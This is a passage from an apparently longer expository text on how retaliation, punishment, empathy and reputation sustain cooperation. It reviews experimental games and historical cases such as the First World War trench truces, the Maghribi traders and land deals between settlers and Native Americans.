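Retaliation sustains cooperation much better when partners stay the same than when they keep changing. In an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs that Dal Bó describes, with δ at 0.9, 55 per cent of choices were cooperative when pairs stayed together and 6 per cent when the experimenters drew new pairs after every round. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, found that small anonymous groups could still sustain some cooperation, and that certain ways of monitoring and punishing one another increased it.

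### Which strategies people use

Two subjects who cooperate throughout could be following tit for tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, and researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone. They therefore assume that each subject keeps to one strategy but occasionally makes mistakes, and work out which mixture of strategies would make the recorded choices most likely. In a few experiments they have also asked subjects to write down their strategies, and the answers broadly agree with the estimates.

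Three strategies account for most of the behaviour in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey: always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. Hardly anyone uses win-stay, lose-shift, which did well in evolutionary simulations. Few people cooperate unconditionally, so most cooperation is backed by the threat of retaliation, as the theory requires. But many of those who retaliate use tit for tat, whose threats are not subgame perfect. This supports Binmore's doubts about subgame perfection as a guide to behaviour.

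### Play with errors

Outside the laboratory, a partner may fail to cooperate by accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, added such accidents to the game. Their 384 subjects at Harvard played with δ = ⅞, and in the main treatments the computer reversed each move with probability ⅛. Subjects knew when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

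With a benefit of 3, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32 per cent of the time, compared with 49 to 61 per cent in the other three treatments. Risk dominance predicted cooperation less well here than in games without errors. By that test, tit for tat should start to beat permanent defection when the benefit rises from 4 to 5, but cooperation rose most between 3 and 4.

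The way people retaliated changed most. In the treatments with cooperative equilibria, they kept cooperating in 63 to 77 per cent of rounds just after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many waited for two defections in a row before retaliating, and some abandoned cooperation for good only after two or three bad rounds.

A short calculation shows why waiting makes sense. Suppose a subject starts out thinking that her partner is equally likely to be a cooperator, who always intends to cooperate, or a defector, who always intends to defect. If one move in eight is accidentally reversed, each cooperative move she sees multiplies the odds that her partner is a cooperator by seven, and each defection divides them by seven. After two cooperative moves and one defection, the odds are still seven to one that the defection was an accident,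 and a second defection makes the odds even.

Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that such leniency is mainly strategic. Their subjects also divided money with a stranger, and generosity there did not seem to be a key factor in who cooperated when the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. Always defecting earned poor returns in those treatments, yet a substantial minority kept doing it, which suggests that the best reply is hard to learn when accidents hide what others intend. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded in finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

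### Paying to punish

In a pair, someone who is cheated can retaliate by defecting. In a larger group, defecting also hurts the members who cooperated, so economists have studied what happens when people can pay to punish a specific member.

The usual setting is a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 to each player, or 1.6 in total. Since contributors get back only 0.4 of each token they give, each player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If everybody contributes everything, each ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A free rider among three full contributors gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, while the other three get 24 each.

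With a second stage added, the players see what the others gave and can spend their own tokens to take three times as many from someone else. If each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens on the free rider, he loses 18 and finishes with 26, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. A credible threat of this punishment would therefore deter free riding. But punishing leaves each contributor with 22 tokens instead of 24, so players who care only about tokens would not punish in a known last round or, by backward reasoning, in any earlier one.

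In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people do punish. Their subjects played ten rounds in which they could punish each other and ten in which they could not, some in fixed groups and some in groups that changed every round. Contributions fell towards zero without punishment. In the fixed groups, they rose when punishment was possible, until more than four in five subjects contributed everything in the final round. About half of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without punishment.

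In fixed groups, people may punish in the hope of profiting from the offender's better behaviour later. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) removed that motive by arranging groups so that no two people met twice. Their 240 students played six rounds with punishment and six without. Of these students, 84 per cent still punished somebody at least once, and about three quarters of the punishments went from people who had given more than average to people who had given less. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent contributed everything, whereas 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

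Free riders tended to give more after others had punished them, which benefited their next group rather than the people who had paid to punish them. When Fehr and Gächter asked subjects how they would feel about a free rider, most reported strong anger. This fits the theory that anger makes threats credible, since subjects punished when a calm, self-interested person would not have, and free riders seem to have expected it. The punishment also fits Binmore's view that people follow habits from everyday life, where they do meet again. The experiment rules out the explanation that subjects punished because they expected to gain from it, but it cannot distinguish between the other two.

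### Punishing the wrong people

These rules also allow free riders to punish contributors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game for ten rounds in fixed groups with 1,120 subjects in 16 cities. They defined antisocial punishment as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen and common in others, including Athens and Muscat, where some subjects punished generous contributors about as heavily as they punished free riders.

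With the same rules and tokens, average contributions under punishment ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused tax evasion or fare dodging. Sixteen groups of students are weak evidence about why countries differ, but they are enough to show that the same power to punish can raise contributions in one population and do little in another, as we would expect if punishment has many equilibria.

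Some antisocial punishment may be revenge. In most of these experiments, subjects did not learn who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) told subjects who had punished them and added a third stage in which they could pay to retaliate. Subjects retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

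In Nikiforakis's game, fear of retaliation deterred people who would otherwise have punished free riders. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that neighbours can police each other. A farmer who burns a raider's hay usually cannot do so anonymously, and the raider may retaliate with the help of his brothers.

### Who gains from punishment

In *Winners don't punish*, Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak (2008) tested whether people who punish earn more. Their 104 subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of δ = ¾. A cooperator paid 1 to give the partner 2 or 3, depending on the treatment, while a defector took 1 from the partner. Some subjects could also punish by paying 1 to make the partner lose 4.

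The option to punish raised cooperation but not average earnings, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. Subjects who punished more tended to earn less. Part of this correlation may come from bad luck, since people who meet many defectors have more reason to punish and would earn less anyway. The highest earners answered defection with defection, as in tit for tat. A player gains 1 by defecting and pays 1 to punish, so defecting against a defector leaves him 2 better off in that round than punishing.

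Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) replied in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* that such experiments end too soon. They compared public goods games of ten rounds with games of fifty. Being able to punish did not raise groups' net earnings over ten rounds, but it did over fifty, because contributions stayed high and members seldom had to punish.

The two findings are compatible because Gächter and colleagues measured what a group earns when its members can punish, while Dreber and colleagues measured which individuals earn most. A group may prosper because a few members pay to punish, even if those members earn less than the ones who don't. Punishment is therefore not necessarily wasteful over long horizons, but someone must still be willing to pay for it. Long horizons also allow feuds to last longer. Gächter and colleagues did not let free riders strike back at identified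 punishers, so their result does not refute Nikiforakis's.

### Small stakes and equal power

The sums in these experiments were small. In Dal Bó's games, a player who cheated a cooperator gained an extra 12.5 or 17.5 cents, and in Dal Bó and Fréchette's, between 1 and 11 cents. In the three largest experiments described here, average earnings for a whole session of repeated prisoner's dilemmas ranged from about $19 to $26. People who give up 17 cents to keep a partner's goodwill might not give up a much larger sum. But higher stakes would also make retaliation more frightening, so it is unclear whether cooperation would rise or fall.

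A larger limitation is that the players had equal power. In these dilemmas, both players had the same payoffs and the same fallback, and in the public goods games everyone could buy punishment on the same terms. No player was strong enough to do as well under retaliation as under cooperation, so these experiments did not test the prediction that such a player will cheat no matter how patient he is.

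Subjects also could not seize what a partner had already earned, put him out of the game or force him to contribute, so every victim could retaliate for as long as the game continued. Fudenberg and colleagues started everyone with 50 units, worth $1.67, because some payoffs were negative. Nobody fell below 19 units, and in the main treatments only 4 of 278 subjects ever fell below 40. A free rider who lost heavily in a public goods game received a fresh 20 tokens in the next round.

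## Laboratory experiments on empathy, fairness and theft

The threat of retaliation sustains most cooperation in repeated games. To test whether concern for a partner can also lead people to cooperate, psychologists have tried to change how much subjects care about the other player, usually by asking them to imagine how that person feels, and then had them play a single round.

### Empathy in a single round

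In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, Batson and Moran (1999) had 60 female students play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and led some of them to feel empathy for the other player. These students cooperated more than the others, whether the experimenters presented the game as a social exchange or a business transaction. Among the others, presenting it as a business transaction reduced cooperation.

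Some of those who cooperated may have wanted equal shares and expected their partner to cooperate too. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, ruled this out by telling 60 women that their partner had already defected. Of the women in whom empathy had been induced, 45 per cent still cooperated, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

An inequity-averse player would defect in this position, while a player with enough empathy would cooperate. The result is therefore better evidence of concern for the partner than of a preference for equality. It also supports the theory's prediction that one-sided concern is risky, since nearly half of the empathic women let someone who had cheated them keep the highest payoff.

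The evidence is thin, however. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) points out that Batson and Moran had only ten women in each condition, that the players' lottery tickets were worth about 50 cents on average, and that nobody had replicated the result. In the much larger 2019 experiment, 474 students in Cologne each divided €10 with a stranger, either keeping €8 or splitting the money equally. Before choosing, 240 of them wrote three sentences about the stranger's feelings, and the other 234 wrote about yesterday's weather. In the first group, 37 per cent split the money equally, compared with 31 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 15.

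This was a harder test than the dilemma. The equal split moves €3 from the giver to the stranger, so a player who cares only about the two amounts needs an empathy weight of 1 to choose it. Someone whose weight rose from 0.1 to 0.6 would start cooperating with a defector in the farmers' game but would still keep €8 here. The instruction also raised average empathy ratings only from 2.2 to 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. And nothing suggested that the stranger was in need, which is part of Batson's definition of empathic concern.

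Batson wrote in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) that 35 years of experiments had given quite strong support to the idea that empathic concern produces real altruism. Few of those experiments required people to give up money to help someone. Until someone repeats the dilemma experiments with hundreds of subjects and larger sums, it is safer to assume that imagining another person's feelings for a few minutes makes people willing to give up a little, and perhaps no more.

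### Empathy after accidents

Empathy may help sustain cooperation more than it helps start it. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental failures to cooperate reduced cooperation when the partner played strict tit for tat. In *The benefits of empathy* (2010), Rumble, Van Lange and Parks also found that such accidents reduced cooperation, but not when empathy motivated the players.

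An empathic player can be as lenient as the subjects Fudenberg and his colleagues studied without estimating the odds that a defection was an accident. But like generous tit for tat, she may forgive too much, and a partner who knows she will attribute every defection to bad luck can exploit her.

### Unfair partners and outsiders

People feel more concern for some people than for others. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (2006), Tania Singer and colleagues had 16 men and 16 women play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. The subjects then watched from a brain scanner as both actors received painful shocks. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in brain areas that also respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, this response was much weaker in men, and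 an area associated with reward became more active, especially in men who said they wanted revenge.

A sample of thirty-two people is too small to settle whether men and women differ, and brain activity doesn't establish how people would act. But if concern for others does fade after they treat us unfairly, empathy weakens deterrence less than it would if its weight were fixed, because a raid makes the victim care less about the raider and so more willing to retaliate.

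In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe (2017) questioned Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees, and Greeks about Germans. People who felt more empathy for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to see them harmed. The reverse was true of people who felt more empathy for their own group, even after allowing for how empathic each person was in general. These correlations suggest that a general measure of empathy is a poor guide to how people will treat a rival group, but they do not show that raising people's empathy for their own group would make them more hostile to outsiders.

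People may favour insiders partly because they expect the favour to be returned. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, pooled 212 results and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was larger in games where each player's payoff depended on the other's choice than in games where one player divided money. We would expect affection alone to produce similar gaps in both kinds of game.

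Empathy can also cause problems within a group. In *Empathy-induced altruism*, Batson and Ahmad (2009) describe social dilemmas in which people who feel empathy for one member put that member's welfare ahead of the group's. They argue that this sometimes threatens the common good more than selfishness does, although only some experiments show a loss to the group.

Some evidence suggests that induced empathy has effects after people leave the laboratory. In *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), Batson and colleagues led students to feel empathy for a convicted murderer. The students' attitudes towards murderers had barely improved by the end of the session, but one to two weeks later they were clearly more favourable than those of students in the comparison group. However, expressing an attitude requires no sacrifice. The dilemma and dictator experiments measured a single choice made soon after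 the instruction, so they do not show whether the same people would still give anything up a week later.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the only subgame-perfect outcomes give the proposer everything or nearly everything. But any division can be a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject any smaller offer and the proposer knows it.

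Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Colin Camerer's *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) reports that about half of offers below a fifth of the total are rejected. Even a greedy proposer therefore has good reason to make a generous offer, because he can expect about 43 for himself if he offers 15 out of 100, but nearly 60 if he offers 40, which few people refuse.

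In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the responder cannot refuse the split. Proposers still give away about 20 to 30 per cent in the experiments that the 2019 empathy paper surveys, so fear of rejection explains only part of what they offer in the ultimatum game.

Most of these subjects were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the stake on average, and rejected only one offer in 21. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often rejected generous offers as well as low ones, and Henrich and colleagues link this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift creates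 an obligation to the giver.

Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. Individual differences such as wealth or age did not consistently predict people's behavior. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reported a second round of fieldwork, which again found fairer offers where people bought more of their food. Data from fifteen societies cannot show whether markets make people fair or fair dealing makes markets possible. But we would expect this variation in a game with many equilibria if people play the equilibrium they know from home.

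### Why people reject money

A responder might reject a low offer because she dislikes unequal shares, is angry at how the proposer has treated her, or wants a reputation for refusing bad terms. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) separated the first two motives by keeping the offer at eight for the proposer and two for the responder while changing what else the proposer could have offered.

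| The proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8, 2 |
|---|---|
| **5, 5** | 44% |
| **2, 8** | 27% |
| **None** | 18% |
| **10, 0** | 9% |

If responders cared only about the final shares, all four figures would be the same. Dislike of inequality can explain the 18 per cent who refused when the proposer had no choice. The additional refusals when he could have split the money equally look like a response to his intentions. *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000) describes a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount that fits this reading. Her responders rejected low offers less often when a computer had drawn them at random.

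In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) changed the rules of the ultimatum game so that the proposer kept his share whatever the responder did. Rejecting an offer now hurt only the responder and made the shares more unequal. Between 30 and 40 per cent still rejected unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent under the usual rules, and about as many did so when the proposer would never find out. Neither a desire for equal shares nor a desire for revenge explains these rejections. Yamagishi and colleagues interpret them as the kind of emotional commitment that Frank described, which can earn people a reputation that benefits them in the long run.

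People also respond to reputation directly. Fehr and Fischbacher's *The nature of human altruism* (2003) reports an experiment in which responders played ten ultimatum games with different partners. When later proposers could see what a responder had accepted before, just over 80 per cent of responders demanded more than they did when nobody could see. They evidently understood the difference between private and public refusals, so it is harder to dismiss private refusals as a confused attempt to build a reputation.

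High stakes weaken these motives. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in north-east India and found that rejections of low offers fell towards zero as the sum grew. People offered a fifth of a very large sum will usually accept it. Indignation is therefore an unreliable restraint on a powerful bargainer when the stakes are large.

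### When players can take

Fewer people give money in dictator games when they can also take it. John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. About 70 per cent of dictators gave something, but only about 10 per cent did when they could instead take up to $5 from the other player. When both players had worked for their money, about two thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, although nobody could have stopped them from taking or punished them for it.

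In Bosman and van Winden's experiment, 78 subjects in Amsterdam first spent half an hour on a computer task that paid up to 15 guilders (about $7.50 at the time). The experimenters then paired them at random and let one of each pair, the taker, claim any percentage of what the other had earned. Before the transfer, the victim could destroy any part of her own earnings. Revenge cost her less the more the taker claimed. If he claimed 70 per cent, each dollar she destroyed cost her 30 cents and him 70, and if he claimed 90 per cent, it cost her 10 cents and him 90.

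A victim who cared only about money would destroy nothing unless the taker claimed everything, so a taker facing such a victim could claim 99 per cent. The takers claimed 58.5 per cent on average, and only three of the 39 claimed nothing. The last column of the table, calculated from the individual results, gives the share of the victim's earnings that takers actually received.

| Take rate | Pairs | Victims who destroyed income | Taker's average gain |
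|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 50%** | 9 | 0 | 21% |
| **50–67%** | 11 | 0 | 59% |
| **70%** | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| **75–100%** | 8 | 5 | 31% |

Takers did best by claiming somewhat more than half. The threat of destruction made extreme claims unprofitable, but victims still kept little more than a third of what they had earned. The inequity-aversion model predicts the takers' behaviour poorly. Bosman and van Winden calculate that, under the model, 40 per cent of takers would take nothing and none would take more than two thirds. In the experiment, about half took 70 per cent or more.

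Seven of the eight victims who destroyed income destroyed all or nearly all of it. The eight reported much more irritation and contempt than the other victims, but only slightly more anger. They gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had done. Of the 22 victims who said what take rate they had expected, only those who had expected to lose less destroyed any income. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who are used to losing most of what they produce may resist less than people who have just begun to lose it.

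Bosman and van Winden published a revised version of the experiment as *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-Take Experiment* (2002). In later work, emotion explains less of the punishment. In *Do Negative Emotions Explain Punishment in Power-to-Take Game Experiments?*, Galeotti attributes about 70 per cent of the punishment in such games to the particular way the rules let victims punish, though he finds that negative emotions still matter once he removes that effect.

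In both the ultimatum game and the power-to-take game, the person who punishes is also the victim. *Do humans really punish altruistically* raises the same point about public goods experiments, where the offender has usually harmed the punisher along with everyone else, so the motive may be revenge. These results give us little reason to expect bystanders to make sacrifices to defend a weaker neighbour.

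### Turning theft into trade

Burning her own harvest is a crude defence for a victim of theft. She has a better one if the thief would gain more from her continued work than from her stores. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) describes a small laboratory economy in which subjects could specialise in what they produced best and exchange it. They could also freely take other people's goods, and no authority enforced property rights.

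Respect for property emerged in some groups but not in others. It emerged where subjects formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the other members that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and showed by their actions that they meant it. As in the stag hunt, each subject needed evidence that the others would cooperate, as well as the knowledge that cooperation would benefit them.

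Kimbrough and colleagues also gave some groups private means of protecting their goods, which tended to make average outcomes worse. Security reduces arming in the models of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, but the laboratory result suggests that not every means of self-protection helps. Subjects who can guard their own goods may have less reason to persuade others, and property depended on persuasion in the successful groups. The averages alone do not show that this caused the worse outcomes.

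A follow-up by Kimbrough, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, shows how subjects can use stealing as a way to trade. He simulated the economy with software agents that returned favours and adjusted their behaviour by trial and error. When property was secure, the agents behaved much as people did. When theft was possible, their behaviour no longer matched, because in five of six sessions the human subjects invented a convention of "mutual taking". Each let the other take goods from his store and took goods in return, and this exchange crowded out theft. When Kimbrough made the same convention available to the software agents, they adopted it and matched human behaviour again.

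Theft and this kind of trade involve the same physical act of taking. They differ in what each side expects the other to allow, and in the prospect that a partner who takes without giving will find nothing to take next time. Six sessions are a small sample, and Kimbrough and colleagues' earlier experiment had more mixed results, so the five successes do not show how often people would succeed elsewhere.

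Early experience can also leave a group less able to trade. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, divided subjects among three virtual villages that could import one good only by building a long-distance trade network. Subjects who had first lived with unenforced property rights were worse at forming the personal relationships that specialisation required, so they took less advantage of long-distance trade when it became possible.

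## Historical cases of cooperation between rivals

Soldiers, merchants and states have cooperated with rivals without a shared authority forcing them to. In each case, more than one explanation fits their behavior.

### Truces in the trenches

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and in many places opposing soldiers had largely stopped trying to kill each other. British infantry let Germans walk about within rifle range, and neither side shelled the roads the other used to bring up food. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system in 1980, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod drew on Ashworth's work for a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

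Axelrod treats the opposing battalions, each of about a thousand men, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Killing enemy soldiers weakens a unit that one may later have to fight in a major battle, so shooting is the better choice in the short run whatever the other side does. Yet both sides prefer quiet to steady mutual killing. In the trenches, unlike in a war of movement, the same units faced each other for long periods, so each could punish the other's aggression.

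Battalions changed places with those behind them about every eight days, which might have ended their understandings with the enemy. But the outgoing men told their replacements what each side tolerated, so an understanding could outlast the unit that had reached it.

Each side also made sure the other did not mistake restraint for weakness. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners landed a few accurate shots to show what they could do. When one side went too far, the other often hit back two or three times as hard.

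The artillery had less reason to keep the peace, because its guns stood further back and the enemy could not easily hurt the gunners. This gave them a higher fallback payoff. The infantry, who would suffer the reprisals, gave the gunners' forward observers delicacies and asked them not to start trouble.

The high commands wanted constant aggression. They court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions for open truces, but they could not easily tell who was aiming to miss. One British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so punctually that some Germans crept out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Headquarters could see that the gun was in action, while the regular timing let the Germans know when to keep away. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

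Raids ended the informal truces between British and German troops in the trenches of the First World War. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to 200 men to attack the enemy's trenches, and nobody could fake the resulting prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked another, and the battalions could no longer limit their retaliation. By Axelrod's account, British commanders ordered the raids mainly to show their French allies that they were doing their share, and did not plan to break the truces.

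Axelrod's explanation fits these events well, but his examples come from quiet sectors, so they are better evidence of how truces worked than of how common they were. The soldiers also did not play tit for tat. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that attacks and reprisals occurred without escalating, and argues that this contradicts the usual reading. If each side fired three shells for every one it received, one shell would bring three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests this did not happen because the side that fired first did not multiply the response again, and because many shots missed. If each side answered only hits, and one shell in four hit, three shells would score 0.75 hits on average, so the exchange would die out.

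A more basic objection is that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma. The statistician Andrew Gelman raises it in a post for Good Authority and credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the point in 1986. Gelman argues that a soldier who shoots gains little and draws fire, so holding fire is in his interest even in the short run. A reader commenting on *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) defends Axelrod by arguing that the game was repeated. That doesn't answer Gelman, because if a soldier doesn't benefit from shooting in a single round, the threat of later rounds isn't needed to explain why he holds his fire.

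The dispute is about whether T, the payoff from attacking an enemy who holds fire, really exceeded R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Axelrod notes that units received replacements for their casualties, which reduces the advantage of killing a few men before a battle. But soldiers made a point of displaying their power to retaliate, which would have been pointless if the other side had no reason to attack. Part of that reason may have been that headquarters could punish a battalion for staying quiet. The truces are therefore good evidence that men use threats to keep a peace, but weaker evidence that they were overcoming the temptation Axelrod describes.

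Concern for the enemy may also have grown out of the truces. After a salvo from behind the German lines interrupted one truce, a Saxon soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologised, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this as a sign that cooperation had changed the men's payoffs by making them care about each other. Raids had the opposite effect, because soldiers felt they owed it to dead comrades to avenge them. Because this concern developed after the truces began, it can help explain why they lasted but not how they started.

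### The Maghribi traders

A merchant who sends goods overseas has to trust an agent to sell them, and the agent can steal the goods or lie about the price. Jewish merchants from North Africa, known as the Maghribi traders, faced this problem in the eleventh century. They used one another as agents across the Muslim Mediterranean, and hundreds of their letters survive from a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that a coalition of traders kept agents honest, because an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others.

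A merchant would normally lose by shunning a useful agent who had cheated, but Greif argues that he loses nothing if he expects other merchants to shun the agent too. An agent with no other prospects has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10, the discount factor δ is 0.8, and half of all working relationships end each season for reasons such as bankruptcy. An agent in good standing quickly finds another employer. If cheating would end his career, a premium of 2.5 a season over what he could earn elsewhere keeps him honest, because losing it for ever would cost him 2.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 10. A known cheat can expect the premium only while his present job lasts, so his effective δ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and he needs a premium of 15. Because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest, even a merchant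 who cares nothing for the original victim will hire someone else.

If merchants instead expect others to keep hiring a cheat, he is no more expensive to hire than anyone else, and nobody has a reason to avoid him. Shunning cheats and continuing to hire them are therefore both equilibria. Greif thinks the Maghribis settled on shunning, while merchants in twelfth-century Genoa relied more on courts and on retaliation by the victim alone.

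In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, but argue that the traders also used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did.

The argument depends partly on how to read individual letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that people were repudiating him over a charge of embezzlement. Edwards and Ogilvie say that someone had accused him in a court of law. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) replies that the word translated as "court" could mean any place where people gathered. Abūn later cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network, so the shunning that deterred cheats could also ruin a trader over a rumour.

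A trader named Khallūf sold a colleague's pepper cheaply and later sold his own for more. He shared the extra gain, though he had no legal duty to do so and planned to do less business with the colleague. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to part on easy terms. Both readings are plausible, and the letter alone doesn't show which is right.

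Greif also finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents among all the cases that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. At most six of the 745 documents in one collection are court papers that may concern trade disputes. Greif concedes that these low numbers do not by themselves show that courts were unimportant, because an effective court may deter cheating and so hear few cases. He relies on other evidence that the courts were weak. The Jewish court awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments and had trouble tracing people who left. One merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who had kept his money.

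His comparison with Genoa is suggestive, but the figures measure different things. About 2 per cent of the Maghribis' agents in his sample were Muslim. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents. The first figure is a share of agents and leaves out Jewish agents from other communities, while the second is a share of money. The merchants' letters provide stronger support. Some 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' conduct, whereas none of the thousands of letters in one sixteenth-century Genoese archive discloses the details of a deal to outsiders.

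A boycott may work without the whole group joining it. Bernstein studied more than 200 of the letters for *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) and argues that close ties within each trading centre, and a few links between centres, could spread news of misconduct far enough. According to Goold's summary of an earlier draft, in *HLS Private Law Workshop* (2017), an agent had much to fear even if the news reached only the people he usually dealt with. An outsider who cheated one Maghribi also risked losing business with the rest. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), the historian Jessica Goldberg likewise concludes that the business community's ability to act as a group helped enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed.

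The surviving letters may make reputation look more effective than it was. Goold notes that minor agents wrote most of them to two very influential merchants in Fustat, whom few agents would have dared to cheat. A small trader whose agent robbed him may have been less able to spread the news, and few letters from such traders survive.

The traders' clearest collective action was against the ruler of Sicily. When he imposed an extra tariff, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he removed the tariff after a year, according to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*. They had no means of fighting him, but unlike farmers whose wealth was in land, they could take their business elsewhere.

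### Raid or trade in North America

European settlers and their governments bought some Native American land by treaty and took some by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) ask why they sometimes bought and sometimes fought. They start from the bargaining model of war, in which a sale is better for both sides than a fight. They argue that the two sides mostly negotiated while their strength was fairly even, and that fighting became more common in the nineteenth century as the balance shifted.

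Anderson and McChesney also argue that settlers had more to gain from war when others did most of the fighting and paid for it. Settlers who served in a local militia risked their own lives and lost time on their farms. After its war with Mexico in the 1840s, the United States kept a larger standing army, so soldiers took most of the risk and taxpayers elsewhere paid most of the cost. The army's officers could also advance their careers through war.

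A subsidised army lowers the price settlers will pay for land, but the two sides go to war only if something also prevents a deal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that some land is worth 100 to either side, the settlers would win a war for it seven times in ten, and fighting would cost each side 30. War is worth 40 to the settlers and nothing to the tribe, so the settlers would pay up to 60 for the land. If the army bears 25 of the settlers' cost, war is worth 65 to them and they will pay at most 35. The tribe would still rather sell at that price than fight.

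Commitment problems could have undermined land agreements between tribes and the government. Tribal leaders often could not bind everyone who used the land, especially among the mobile peoples of the Plains, and the government could not stop settlers from crossing a boundary it had just agreed to. A tribe that gave up land also had to expect further demands from a stronger neighbour. A narrower range of acceptable prices leaves less room to compensate for these problems.

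The timing fits Anderson and McChesney's argument, since fighting was most intense from the 1850s to the 1870s. But in those decades railways and gold discoveries also brought many settlers west, and the fighting moved to the Plains, where agreements were harder to make. It is hard to separate the army's effect from the effects of these changes with evidence from only one country.

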